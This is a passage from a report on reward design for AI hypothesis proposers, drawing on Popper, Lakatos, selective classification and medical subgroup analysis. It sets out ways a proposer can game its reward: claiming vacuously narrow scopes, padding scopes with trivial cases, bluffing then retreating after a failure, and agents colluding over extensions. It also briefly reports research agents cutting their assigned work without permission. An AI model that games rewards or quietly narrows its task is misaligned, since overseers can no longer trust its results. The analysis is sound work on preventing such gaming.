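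Most of the evidence that models exploit their rewards also concerns weak postconditions, the equivalent of a wide tolerance. Yan and colleagues print trivial specifications from training on verification alone, and these contain empty guarantees but no impossible preconditions. In the other training runs, Re:Form's first implication and SpecRL's rule against "requires false" gave strong preconditions little chance to appear. The models were also small, so a far more capable proposer might behave differently.

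Dafny may have discouraged impossible preconditions even when the reward did not. It checks that every call to a method meets that method's precondition, so if a method requires something impossible, the methods that call it will usually fail verification. Many hypotheses have nothing else depending on them, at least when they are new, so a proposer could declare an empty scope without causing a failure elsewhere.

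## Rewards that make a narrow scope cost something

The philosopher Karl Popper (1957) argued in *Philosophy of Science* that a good theory forbids certain things to happen, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. He had illustrated the idea in a 1934 book with claims about orbits. "All planets move in circles" forbids less than "all heavenly bodies move in circles" because it allows a moon to have an orbit of any shape. "All planets move in ellipses" forbids even less because a circle is a kind of ellipse. Changing "heavenly bodies" to "planets" narrows the scope, and a claim with an empty scope forbids nothing. Changing "circles" to "ellipses" resembles loosening the tolerance.

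Popper's best-known criterion, that some possible observation must be able to refute a scientific theory, doesn't exclude tiny scopes. A claim about steel balls of exactly 1 mm or 3 mm meets it, because a repeat measurement could come out differently. Popper thought it more important to compare how much theories forbid. But a claim that forbids more is also more likely to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he held theories with more content to be less probable. A proposer that earns points only when its claims survive testing therefore has a reason to claim little.

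### A reward for coverage

One remedy is to pay for coverage as well as survival. Let m be the claim's coverage, the share of the cases of interest that lies inside its declared scope. The proposer earns m points if the claim survives and loses c points if a test refutes it. If p is the chance of survival, the expected reward is

pm − (1 − p)c

This is a proposal, and no published study seems to have used it to train or score proposers of scientific hypotheses. The table shows an example with three scopes and invented numbers.

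| Scope | Coverage m | Chance of survival p | Reward for survival alone | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.089 | 0.049 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.350 | −0.050 |
| Wide | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | −0.400 | −3.200 |

A reward for survival alone favours the narrow scope. The coverage reward favours the middle scope when c is below 3.9 and the narrow scope when c is higher. Above c = 9.9, even the narrow scope has a negative expected reward, so the proposer does best to claim nothing.

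To see how the penalty sets the proposer's caution, rewrite the expected reward as p(m + c) − c. Suppose the proposer is considering whether to add more cases, with coverage Δ. Let q be the chance that the claim survives the tests on those cases, given that it survives the others. Adding them changes the expected reward to pq(m + c + Δ) − c, so it pays to add them when

q > (m + c) / (m + c + Δ)

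Moving from the narrow scope to the middle one adds 0.4 of coverage, and q is 0.90/0.99, or about 91%. The proposer should widen its scope if c = 1, which requires a q of only 73%, but not if c = 5, which requires 93%. For the next move, to the wide scope, q is 33%. That move would require at least 50% even with no penalty, because a refutation also forfeits the coverage the proposer would otherwise have earned.

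The right penalty also depends on how thorough the test designer is. Suppose the survival chances in the table come from 20 independent tests, and the designer runs 100 instead. The middle scope's survival chance falls from 90% to 59%, and the narrow scope's from 99% to 95%. With c = 1, the middle scope is now worth −0.11 and the narrow one 0.05. Improving the test designer without lowering the penalty would therefore push the proposer back toward narrow claims.

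The formula also leaves out the tolerance. Whoever gives the reward has to set the tolerance too, or count a case toward m only if the claim rules out wrong outcomes for that case. The negative tests for program specifications check for this.

### Chow's rule and the risk-coverage curve

Engineers faced a similar choice with machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters. A machine that can decline to classify an unclear character makes fewer mistakes but leaves more work for people. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule, which is to classify a character only if the expected penalty for a mistake is lower than the penalty for declining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and declining scores 0, the machine should answer when its chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and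 90% for c = 9.

The rule for widening a scope gives the same threshold when a proposer who has claimed nothing is deciding whether to claim every case at once. Philosophers use similar calculations for beliefs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, a true belief is worth R and a false one −W, and setting W larger than R gives more weight to avoiding error than to finding truth.

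One failure refutes a whole claim about every case in S, whereas a machine making separate predictions, such as reading characters, loses points only for the characters it misreads. Suppose there are 1,000 equally important cases, the proposer already covers half of them, and c = 1. Adding one more case earns 0.001 points and puts 1.5 points at risk, so it raises the expected score only if the chance that the new case refutes the claim is below about 0.07%. If the designer tests 20 of the 1,000 cases at random, the new case has a 2% chance of being tested, so the proposer should add it only if the chance that its formula fails there is below about 3%. If the designer is good at finding weak cases, the acceptable chance of failure is much lower.

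*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes the trade-off with a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the probability that a classifier accepts a case drawn from a fixed distribution, and risk is its average error on the cases it accepts. The curve shows the best achievable combinations of the two. A classifier that rejects every case makes no errors, so a low error rate is uninformative unless the coverage is also given.

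El-Yaniv and Wiener also ask how much a classifier can cover if it must never be wrong. If one rule in a finite list of candidates is correct, the best strategy is to predict only where all the candidates that fit the data agree. The guaranteed coverage then approaches 100% as the amount of data grows. With infinitely many candidates, there may be no such guarantee. Even when the candidates are simple linear classifiers, some distributions leave no way to avoid errors except to make no predictions.

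A proposer could set a cautious scope in much the same way. Suppose the proposer that timed steel balls of 1 mm and 3 mm in glycerine is undecided between its straight line and a square law. The two formulas agree to within 10% from about 0.96 to 1.06 mm and from about 2.6 to 3.5 mm. If one of the formulas is right, the proposer could declare those ranges without knowing which. A measurement at 2 mm would then settle which formula to keep and allow a much wider scope.

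All these rules need good estimates of the chance of being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. A proposer that overestimates this chance will declare too broad a scope at any given penalty.

### Penalties for wrong answers from language models

Developers have recently applied the same arithmetic to language models that make up facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than t confident. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is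 3 points. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores commercial question-answering systems with a penalty of 4, which makes answering worthwhile above 80% confidence. *TIAR* (2026) notes that a common training reward of +1, 0 and −1 fixes the threshold at 50%, however hard the questions are.

Stating a penalty does not guarantee that a model will act on it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, a higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less, when it should have made them abstain more. Larger models respond more to the threshold. According to Moon, the four frontier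 models in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 each would have scored higher by never answering.

The arbiter could therefore check a proposer by asking, before any tests, for a declaration of scope at each of several penalties, such as 0.5, 1 and 5. As the penalty rises, the scope should stay the same or shrink. If it grows, or never changes even when the penalty is very large, the proposer is probably ignoring the reward. Nobody seems to have tried this with hypotheses.

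Training on the penalty doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained three models with different rewards for abstaining (−0.5, 0 and +0.5). The share of questions the models answered varied by less than five percentage points across these rewards in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

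Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, found a worse outcome when they trained a small model on a mixture of easy and hard questions in which answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering held-out easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer those questions, it was still right at least 94% of the time. The hard questions had lowered its general tendency to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a larger model also stopped answering and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

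A developer could easily miss this failure, because average reward rises toward zero as a model stops giving answers that lose points. A proposer trained on many difficult phenomena might learn to declare very narrow scopes for every phenomenon, even where its formulas were good, while its average reward improved. To notice this, developers would have to track coverage separately.

Che and colleagues also show that a common training method can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. The method compares each attempt with a group of other attempts at the same question and rescales the rewards. When at most one attempt in the group is an answer, a penalty of any size acts like a penalty of 1. A developer who set c to 5 to make a proposer cautious might therefore get the same behaviour as with c = 1.

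Their solution is to make the model answer every question and report its confidence, and to apply the threshold only after training. In three runs with the small model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. For hypotheses, the proposer could predict the outcome of every case on a list and give its confidence in each prediction. The arbiter would then declare the scope to be the cases above some confidence level. This is also only a proposal, and it has a loophole. If the proposer earned points only for accurate confidence, it could submit a wrong formula, report zero confidence and get full marks. Che and colleagues avoid this by adding a larger reward for being correct.

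*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a related approach that rewards coverage more directly. The user chooses how much risk to tolerate, and the training method calculates the matching confidence threshold from a set of answers. But a threshold that works for one kind of case can fail for another. When Moon set a threshold using trivia questions and applied it to a different set of questions, the models did worse than if they had never answered.

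### How to count the cases

The coverage reward assumes somebody can measure m, but the result depends on how they count cases. Take the claim that Stokes's law holds up to a Reynolds number of 0.27, and suppose the cases of interest go up to 1,000. On a linear scale from 0 to 1,000, the claim covers about 0.03% of the range. On a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 1,000, where each tenfold increase counts equally, it covers about half. For balls of one material in one liquid, counted by diameter, it covers about 2.4%.

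The choice of scale determines whether an honest proposer should submit the claim. With c = 1 and a 99% chance of survival, the expected reward is about −0.01 on the linear scale and 0.475 on the logarithmic one. A logarithmic scale suits Stokes's law better because people use the law for particles of very different sizes. But a logarithmic scale can't start at zero, so somebody has to choose its lower end. Starting at 0.000001 instead of 0.0001 raises the coverage from 49% to 60% for the same claim.

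There seems to be no neutral way of counting. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, tried to measure the content of sentences by logic alone, but their measures apply only within a chosen language. El-Yaniv and Wiener likewise define coverage relative to a distribution of cases. Somebody other than the proposer therefore has to fix the distribution before the proposer declares its scope.

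It is often most sensible to weight cases by how the claim will be used. An engineer designing a pond to settle fine silt cares about small grains in water, and Stokes's law may cover nearly all of those. For somebody studying gravel in a river, its coverage would be almost zero. Even when the use is known, coverage depends on whether it is measured by number of grains or by mass. If a sample of quartz sediment contains 1,000 grains of 0.05 mm for every grain of 1 mm, Stokes's law covers 99.9% of the grains but only 11% of the mass, and the engineer probably cares about mass.

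Weighting by use has two drawbacks. A new hypothesis in basic science may have no use yet, and a rare use may matter a great deal, as when a drug is dangerous for one patient in a thousand. A proposer could exclude those patients and lose only 0.1% of its coverage, so the person setting the weights has to give such cases extra weight.

A proposer can also pad its scope with cases that are trivial to predict. A ball with the same density as the liquid doesn't sink, and Stokes's law correctly predicts a speed of zero. So does any formula that makes speed proportional to the difference in density, even if it is wrong about size or viscosity. If 40 of 100 listed cases are balls of this kind, a proposer with a bad formula can raise its coverage from 0.1 to 0.5 by including them. Checking that the claim rules out wrong outcomes wouldn't catch this, because the claim does rule out a sinking ball.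 The arbiter could instead give no credit for cases that a very simple formula already gets right.

### A minimum scope set by whoever asked the question

The person who asked the question could set a minimum coverage instead of rewarding broader coverage, and the arbiter could reject any hypothesis that falls below it. With a minimum of 0.4, the narrow scope in the example would be ineligible, and even a reward for survival alone would favour the middle one.

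Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, show that not much is lost by setting a minimum instead of a penalty. They compare a classifier that receives a fixed penalty for declining, one that must keep its error rate below a limit, and one that must cover a minimum share of cases. The best strategy has the same form in all three, accepting the least risky cases up to some cut-off. Their proof concerns separate predictions with known probabilities, so it applies to scopes only by analogy. The analogy suggests choosing whichever number somebody can set sensibly. For example, the engineer with the settling pond may know which grain sizes the pond has to handle but not what c should be.

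The main drawback is that the asker has to know which cases matter before anyone understands the phenomenon. If the minimum is 0.6, only the wide scope qualifies, and it has a 30% chance of survival. An honest proposer can then only withdraw or submit a claim it expects to fail. The asker should therefore accept "no hypothesis I have covers this" as an answer and consider lowering the minimum.

If the minimum scope is only a percentage of cases, the proposer can meet it with the easiest ones. The asker can prevent this by naming the required cases and the tolerance, much as structuralist philosophers of science treat certain core applications as a fixed part of a theory. The arbiter also has to check that the declaration includes those cases, because the research agents studied by Lee and colleagues often reduced their assigned work without permission.

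### Comparing a claim with its rivals

An arbiter could also count only the cases where a hypothesis disagrees with its rivals, and give it credit if it is right. The two formulas for balls in glycerine differ by more than 10% only between about 1.06 and 2.6 mm. If the proposer of the square law declared a scope of 1 to 3 mm, about 77% of that range would count toward its coverage. Adding trivial cases to the scope would bring no credit as long as the rivals also got them right.

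The arbiter has to choose the rivals, preferably from hypotheses that other proposers have submitted. If the proposer chose them, it could pick ones that were obviously wrong. Even with rivals chosen by the arbiter, the proposer could look for a tiny range in which good rivals happen to fail, so the arbiter would also have to measure how much of the full range was at stake.

The comparison has to use the same cases for each rival. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes far fewer errors, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. Similarly, a hypothesis that has survived every test within a small scope may be no better than a rival that failed once within a much larger one.

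This method takes more work because somebody has to determine every rival's prediction for each case. It can also be unfair to a proposer whose hypothesis is correct but not original. If two proposers independently submit the same formula, their predictions don't differ, so both could end up with no credit. The arbiter would have to treat identical claims as one and split the reward.

### Letting others extend a claim

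Another proposal is to let other agents claim the cases a proposer leaves out. A second proposer could resubmit the same formula with a wider scope, earn credit for the added coverage if the extension survives, and take the penalty if it fails. In the example with c = 1, suppose the original proposer declares the narrow scope, although the formula has a 91% chance of also holding in the additional cases that the middle scope covers. The original proposer can expect 0.089 points, while someone who extends the claim to the middle scope can expect 0.27, about three times as much. Had the original proposer declared the middle scope from the start, their expected score would have been 0.35.

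Other agents determine how wide the scope should be by choosing whether to extend it, so no one has to decide this in advance. The log of excluded tests could help them choose. The arbiter would still have to measure the added coverage and decide whether the second claim uses the same formula.

Rewarding extensions requires extra tests and may discourage agents from looking for formulas. An agent that finds a good formula may earn less than one that tries it on more cases, so the finder should probably get a share of the reward for any extension. The penalty also has to be modest. With c = 5, extending the claim in the example has an expected reward of −0.09, so no agent with the same estimate of the extension's chances would try it.

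Cooperating agents could exploit this arrangement. If one declares the narrow scope and its partner extends the claim after it survives, together they can expect 0.359 points, slightly more than the 0.350 for declaring the middle scope at once. They gain because a failed extension doesn't cancel the reward for the original claim. A proposer allowed to extend its own claims could do the same alone. Deducting a small amount for each extension would remove this advantage, but it would also discourage honest extensions that add only a few cases.

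## Changing the scope after a failed test

When a hypothesis fails a test, the proposer can give it up or keep the formula and declare a smaller scope. Narrowing the scope is often right. Stokes's law fails badly in water, for example, and physicists worked out where it applies instead of discarding it. But a proposer with a worthless formula can also shrink its scope after every failure. To tell legitimate narrowing from this, an arbiter has to look at how the proposer revised the hypothesis.

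### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

The best-known study of such changes is about geometry. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagined a teacher and a class arguing over a formula that Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750. The footnotes show that real mathematicians had made most of the students' moves. The formula is about polyhedra, solids with flat faces. If a polyhedron has V corners, E edges and F faces, then

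V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The class guesses that the formula holds for every polyhedron, and the teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

1. Imagine that the surface is thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. There is now one face fewer, so V − E + F should be 1. For the cube it is 8 − 12 + 5.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
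3. Remove the triangles one by one, in an order that doesn't change the total, until a single triangle is left. It has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, so the total is indeed 1.

A student then produces a cube with a cubical hollow inside it. Its surface consists of two separate cubes, so vertices minus edges plus faces is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The mathematician Simon Lhuilier had published this counterexample in 1812–13, after seeing crystals in a friend's collection that enclosed other crystals.

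One student answers that the hollow cube isn't a polyhedron, because the student now defines a polyhedron as a single surface and the hollow cube has two. When somebody offers two triangular pyramids joined along an edge, which give a total of 3, the student adds another clause to the definition. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. The sentence "all polyhedra satisfy the formula" stays the same, but it covers fewer solids after each change to the definition, and nobody admits that it has lost content. A classmate sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula, which would make the claim true by definition. Lakatos notes that the mathematician Baltzer had proposed something similar in 1860. A proposer that defined "slow flow" as flow in which Stokes's law works would be doing the same.

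Monster-barring has some merit. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) describes the excluded objects as ones that nobody had in mind when they proposed the conjecture, and Euler may well never have thought about hollow solids. But after a failure, anyone can claim that they never had the failing case in mind. When a student finds a fault in the third step of the proof, Lakatos's teacher admits the mistake and refuses to escape with a sentence beginning "I meant". A written scope declaration lets an arbiter check what the proposer meant.

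Another student accepts the hollow cube as a real exception and limits the claim to polyhedra with no cavities. The list of exceptions soon grows to include tunnels and "multiple structure", such as the joined pyramids. Lakatos calls this exception-barring. It is more honest because the loss of content is visible. But the list includes only the exceptions somebody happened to find. Lhuilier and his editor seem to have believed that his list was complete, but nobody noticed the joined pyramids for another twenty years.

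The student then narrows the claim much further, to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The formula is true of all of these, but also of many non-convex solids, such as an L-shaped block. The teacher objects that a claim narrowed for safety may be an understatement, and that the student still has no guarantee that it isn't also an overstatement.

The teacher prefers a third method, lemma-incorporation, and goes back to the proof to find the step that failed. For the hollow cube, the first step fails because its surface does not stretch flat after losing a face. The teacher makes that step a condition, so the formula now covers only polyhedra whose surface does stretch flat. A student replies with a small cube on top of a larger one, which gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Its surface stretches flat, but the second step fails because the top of the larger cube is a square ring around the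 base of the smaller one, and a single diagonal doesn't cut a ring in two. The teacher therefore adds the condition that every diagonal must cut its face into two pieces.

The table shows which solids each version covers. The L-shaped block is an added example.

| Solid | V − E + F | No cavities, tunnels or multiple structure | Convex | Meets the conditions taken from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
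| Cube | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| L-shaped block | 12 − 18 + 8 = 2 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Hollow cube | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Small cube on a larger one | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The small cube on a larger one refutes the version that lists exceptions, and the convex version excludes the L-shaped block, though nothing in the proof requires it. The conditions taken from the proof classify all five solids correctly, and anyone can apply them to a solid not yet examined.

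They still leave out some solids for which the formula holds. A picture frame without mitred corners has ring-shaped faces at the front and back, yet V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. Two steps of the proof fail for this solid, but the errors happen to cancel.

The conditions are not final either. If curved faces are allowed, a cylinder has 3 faces, 2 circular edges and no corners, for a total of 1. It has no diagonals, so the condition that every diagonal cuts its face in two is vacuously true. One student insists that the proof had always assumed there were diagonals to draw. Another answers that nobody had thought of this before the cylinder came up, and that the class should announce it as a new condition instead of pretending it was there all along.

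Most hypotheses about nature don't come with a proof. The nearest equivalent is a derivation or a mechanism. Stokes derived his law by neglecting the fluid's inertia, so when a ball sinks too slowly in water, a physicist can work out where that assumption fails. A proposer that has only fitted a curve to some data has no such assumption to check. It can only list exceptions or narrow its claim to cases that seem safe, so an arbiter should expect its new boundary to be less reliable.

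### Rescues that add a prediction

A proposer can also save a hypothesis by changing one of its auxiliary hypotheses, the extra assumptions that a prediction needs. In an example from *Moving Too Fast*, astronomers who use the Moon's motion to test the law of gravitation assume that light travels in straight lines.

In the chapter *Falsifiability* of his 1934 book, Popper accepted a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it made the whole system easier to test. He also allowed scientists to change their definitions, as long as they then tested the theory again as if it were new.

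Applied literally to scope, the rule would forbid every change that only narrows it, because a smaller scope always leaves fewer ways to refute the claim. The proposer therefore has to add a claim as well. The declaration for Stokes's law adds one about balls above an Archimedes number of 25. It rules out the speeds that an unrestricted version of the law predicts for water, so observing those speeds would refute the added claim but not the unrestricted version.

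In work on the growth of scientific theories published in 1970, Lakatos later set a stricter standard, requiring each revision to predict some new fact and at least some of those predictions to succeed. He called a series of revisions "degenerating" if it only responded to failures after they occurred. Mayer (2012), writing on a blog about evolution, describes the pattern as moving from one escape to the next, from A to B and then to C as each fails.

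The main objection to such rules is that good rescues often look like excuses at first. In the 1920s physicists found that electrons from beta decay, a kind of radioactivity, had a range of energies. If energy is conserved and the electron is the only particle to come out, every electron from a given kind of nucleus should have nearly the same energy. Niels Bohr was prepared to narrow the scope of the law, so that energy would be conserved on average but not in each decay. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle carried off the missing energy. This looked like an excuse, because the particle was proposed to explain the missing energy and Pauli himself feared that nobody would ever detect it. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956, and physicists now call it the neutrino.

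Popper also misjudged such a case. His example of a bad rescue was George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's suggestion that objects shrink slightly in the direction they move, which explained why an experiment had failed to detect the Earth's motion through space. Popper wrote that the suggestion had no testable consequences. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum later pointed out that it did, and Popper conceded the mistake.

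An arbiter would therefore judge poorly if it had to decide at once whether a revision was an evasion. It can instead accept the revision as an untested hypothesis that gets no credit until it passes a test of its own. One such test of Pauli's idea was available early on. If the hidden particle takes a share of a fixed amount of energy, no electron should come out with more than that amount, and experiments in the 1930s supported this.

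### Theories that help to choose their own applications

In the 1970s the philosophers Joseph Sneed and Wolfgang Stegmüller took a more permissive view of failed cases. In their account, known as structuralism, a theory is a pair ⟨K, I⟩ (*Structuralism in Physics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002). K is the formal core, which includes the laws, and I is the set of intended applications, the pieces of the world that the theory is supposed to explain. Physicists can add new applications to I.

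Scientists can also remove applications from a theory's scope. Tuomela (1978), in *On the Structuralist Approach to the Dynamics of Theories*, explains that Stegmüller singles out a subset I₀ of a theory's applications, made up of the standard examples to which its originator first applied it successfully. For Newton's mechanics, these include the solar system, some comets, falling bodies near the Earth's surface, tides and pendulums. Scientists who hold the theory keep its core K and I₀ fixed. If the theory fails for an application outside I₀, they may conclude that the case was never one of its applications. Tuomela calls this the principle of autodetermination, because the theory helps to determine which applications it has.

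Light is a plausible historical example. Newton thought light consisted of particles, which would have put it within the scope of his mechanics. When nineteenth-century physicists came to treat light as a wave, they stopped expecting particle mechanics to explain it but didn't regard the mechanics as refuted.

This describes fairly well how scientists treat a theory that has already succeeded, but it would be a dangerous rule for a new hypothesis. If the set I₀ is empty, the proposer can drop any case that goes wrong, and no test can count against the theory. Newton's mechanics had already succeeded with the planets and the tides before anyone gave up on applying it to light, but a new hypothesis may have no successes yet.

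Tuomela objects that Stegmüller wants I₀ to be an explicit list, although Newton never named every falling body he had in mind. An explicit list would help an arbiter, as would the required cases that an asker can set along with a minimum scope. But outside that list, Stegmüller's account gives no way to tell a good reason for dropping a case from a bad one. It also comes close to letting the proposer decide its own scope after seeing the result.

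### Aspirin and the signs of the zodiac

The hollow cube is a real exception to Euler's formula, but an apparent exception in noisy data may be due to chance. If it is, a proposer that narrows the hypothesis's scope to exclude it will give up cases in which the hypothesis is true.

ISIS-2, a trial of more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, compared a month of aspirin with no aspirin. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) breaks down the number of deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease in the first month by the patients' astrological birth signs.

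| Birth sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths without aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| The other ten signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 of 8,587 | 1,016 of 8,600 |

Overall, aspirin lowered the odds of dying by 23%, and the chance of luck producing so large a difference was below one in a million. Aspirin seemed to do nothing for patients born under Libra or Gemini, but the researchers had examined all twelve signs and pooled the two with the least promising results. According to SHEU's *astrology aspirin and your heart*, reviewers had asked for results in various subgroups, and Peto, who objected to such searching, agreed only after including the star signs as a warning.

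The trial's report estimated a 9% increase in deaths for the two signs, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. That is about 2.5 standard deviations worse than the overall result, which would be fairly strong evidence if somebody had named Libra and Gemini in advance. But if aspirin helps people of all twelve signs equally and the signs are equally common, the worst two pooled together will still look about 1.9 standard deviations worse than the true effect on average, because somebody chose them for being the worst.

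A proposer that excluded Libra and Gemini would seem to have improved its hypothesis, since aspirin patients had 21% fewer deaths overall and 25% fewer among the other ten signs. The narrower claim fits better because the proposer drew its boundary from the same data. A test designer could do the reverse by searching a successful trial for a group of patients in which the treatment failed and reporting that failure as a refutation.

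People believe results based on the same mistake when the groups sound more medical than star signs. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 study of 585 patients, only 179 of them women, which suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, or "mini-stroke". The US regulator approved aspirin for this purpose in men only, and did not include women until 1998.

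Researchers have sometimes checked a narrowed claim by running a second trial. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* (Bath, Howard and Hacke, 2025) describes five treatments that showed no significant benefit in a large trial but seemed to help one group of patients. Each time, researchers ran a new trial on that group alone. Four of these trials again found no significant benefit, and nobody has published the results of the fifth.

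The unpublished trial tested the drug piracetam. In the first trial, the researchers planned a separate analysis of patients treated within six hours of a stroke, and the drug made no significant difference to them. The researchers then moved the boundary to seven hours and found a possible benefit, though this wasn't significant either (p = 0.07). Bath and colleagues point out that nobody explained why the drug should work within seven hours but not within six.

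Glyceryl trinitrate, a drug that lowers blood pressure, had a much better case. In the first trial, it seemed to help patients who received it within six hours, a group the researchers had named in advance. Experiments on animals also suggested that early treatment mattered, and a small trial by ambulance crews had gone well. But the follow-up trial, with 1,149 patients, found no significant benefit. The first trial had examined 15 ways of dividing the patients. If each independently had a 5% chance of producing a false lead, the chance of at least one was 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. A narrower scope therefore needs to be tested on fresh data, even when there is a sensible reason for it.

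Bath and colleagues chose these five cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often narrowed claims fail, although the researchers knew of no stroke trial in which this approach had worked. It can be reasonable to expect a treatment to work better in some patients. Doctors had good reason to think that clot-dissolving drugs would help most soon after a heart attack, and Peto notes that some trials therefore planned to compare early and late treatment. He would take one such comparison somewhat more seriously if the researchers had also predicted its direction.

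### A revision rule

The following rule combines these lessons for a proposer that wants to narrow its scope after a failed test:

1. The arbiter records the old version as refuted, along with the test it failed.
2. The proposer submits the narrower claim as a new hypothesis with its own scope declaration.
3. The proposer gives a reason for the new boundary, and the reason must have at least one consequence that somebody can check apart from the failure that prompted it.
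4. The test designer tests the new version on data that played no part in choosing the boundary.
5. The proposer reports how many versions it has tried.

The first part removes an incentive to bluff. In the earlier example of a coverage reward with a penalty of 1 point, an honest proposer declares the middle scope and has an expected reward of 0.35 points. Suppose a proposer may instead declare the wide scope and, if it fails, withdraw it without penalty and fall back on the middle one. If the same set of tests decides both claims, there is a 30% chance that the wide claim survives and earns 1 point, a 60% chance that only the middle one survives and earns 0.5, and a 10% chance that both fail and the proposer loses 1. The expected reward is then 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 points, which is more than the honest proposer's. If the first refutation stays on the record and the proposer loses a point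 for it, the expected reward from bluffing falls to −0.2. After that loss, the proposer can still gain by submitting a better claim.

An invented case shows what the other parts do. The compound K was supposed to stop *E. coli* from growing at 2 mg per litre or more. Suppose the test designer tries K on 12 hospital strains and it fails on 3. The proposer searches the strains' genomes, finds a gene that all 3 have and the other 9 lack, and limits its claim to strains without that gene. The new version fits all 12 results, but this is weak evidence. If the strains differ in 2,000 genes, each present in half of all strains at random, there is a 39% chance that at least one gene would match the failures this well by luck. (Real genes are often inherited together, so the true figure would differ.)

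Giving a reason helps separate a lucky match from a real one. If the proposer says the gene makes an enzyme that destroys K, somebody can check this with the gene-deletion experiment described earlier for ceteris paribus clauses.

Testing the new version on fresh data provides a second check. Suppose K fails on a quarter of all strains, whether or not they have the gene. The chance that the new version passes tests on 10 fresh strains without the gene is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. But if the proposer submits 10 such versions and each is tested on 10 fresh strains, the chance that at least one passes is about 44%. To bring that back to 6%, the test designer would need about 18 strains for each version. An arbiter therefore needs to know how many versions came before to judge how much testing is enough.

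Most of these parts have precedents. Popper wanted scientists to test a rescued theory afresh and judge it as a new one, and Lakatos's students argue for announcing new conditions openly. Lemma-incorporation sets the boundary according to why the claim failed. Bath and colleagues want a narrowed claim to rest on groups defined before the analysis, a plausible explanation and a limited number of comparisons. Medical researchers commonly treat a subgroup result as a hypothesis for a later trial, as in the protocol *Efficacy and safety of Yinaokang capsules on functional recovery*. This report combines these demands into one procedure, applies it to scope declarations and requires an arbiter to keep the record. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on AI proposers.

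The fifth part is the hardest to enforce, because an AI proposer can try thousands of boundaries against old data before it submits one. Those private attempts do little harm if the test data are new, because a boundary that fit the old data by luck has no advantage on new data. The arbiter then needs to count only the versions tested on new data, which it can do from its own records. But a language model may have read about supposedly new results during training or found them in a search, so it is safest to collect the test data after the proposer has submitted its new declaration.

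## How scope disputes were settled in psychology

In the 2010s psychologists repeated many well-known experiments, and a large share of the repeats found a much weaker effect or none. The original researchers often replied that the repeat had changed a condition that mattered, which amounts to saying that the test fell outside the hypothesis's scope. Psychologists call such a condition a moderator, or a hidden moderator if nobody identified it beforehand. Few of the original papers had anything like a Constraints on Generality statement, so readers usually had no stated scope to check the objection against.

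### The pen study and its replication

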